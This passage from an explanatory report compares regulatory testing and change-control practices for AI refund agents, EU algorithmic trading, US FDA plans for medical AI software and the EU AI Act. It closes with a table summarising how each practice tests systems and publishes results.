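Algorithmic trading differs from the retailer's case in other ways too. A trading order has a price and a quantity that software can check against a limit, but no such limit can catch a false promise in an email to a customer. Trading venues can provide test environments and keep a second record of every order, whereas the retailer has to build its own mock systems and has no outside record of what its agent told a customer. A faulty trading algorithm can disrupt a market for everyone, which justifies costly rules, while most of the cost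 of a wrong refund falls on the retailer itself.

### Medical software in the United States

The retailer decides for itself whether a new version needs more tests. A manufacturer of medical software in the United States often has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Asking each time is slow for software that improves with new data. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed manufacturers to get a plan for future changes authorised in advance and then make those changes without a new application for each one.

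The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI software, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first is a description of the planned changes. The second is a protocol that specifies the data, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and how the manufacturer will introduce it. The third is an impact assessment that covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer can use an authorised plan only for the changes it includes.

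For the refund agent, a similar plan could allow the retailer to adopt a newer model if it passes a fixed set of scenarios, and to reword the agent's instructions after repeating every scenario that involves an approval. It could exclude any increase in the 200-euro limit. The main advantage over an ordinary review is that the retailer would set the pass mark before anyone was eager to release a new version. The retailer also has reason to assess changes in combination, given Anthropic's experience with the instruction that shortened Claude Code's answers.

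A plan covers only what its writers foresee. If they had not foreseen that faster service could affect approvals, "resolve in one contact" could have passed every required test. Medical software also usually has a narrower purpose than a business agent, and the manufacturer can often test it on cases with known diagnoses. The retailer has fewer cases where the right answer is certain, and because it rents its model, the supplier may make changes that the plan doesn't cover. No authority reviews plans for refund agents, so a manager under pressure could rewrite one.

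Under a related rule in the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The rule doesn't apply to the retailer's agent, which is not high-risk.

### The practices side by side

The table compares typical practice. Individual companies may do more, as Nubank did when it published both its method and its unfavourable results.

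| | Business agents | Deployment Simulation | UK AI Security Institute | Algorithmic trading, EU | Medical software plans, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is tested | A configured agent | Mainly a model, within OpenAI's product | A model in a simulated job or exercise | A configured trading system | A specific device and its planned changes |
| Question | Is this version good enough to release? | How often will known faults occur, and are there new ones? | Can the model be led to do serious harm, and why? | Will the system obey the rules and keep working under stress? | Will the device remain safe and effective after the change? |
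| Source of cases | Written scenarios, rules and logs | Recent real conversations | Invented scenarios and a rebuilt incident | Test environments and stress tests | Medical data suited to the device's purpose |
| Rarity of failures | Mostly common faults | Down to about 1 in 200,000 messages | Rare and serious, deliberately provoked | Includes extreme market conditions | Depends on the device and its risks |
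| Tester | The company or its supplier | The model's developer | A public body that depends on developers for some access | The firm, under a supervisor | The manufacturer, with FDA review of the plan |
| Publication | Usually none | Method and overall rates, but no conversations | Reports with sensitive details removed | Usually none, but supervisors can request records | Public summaries of authorised devices |
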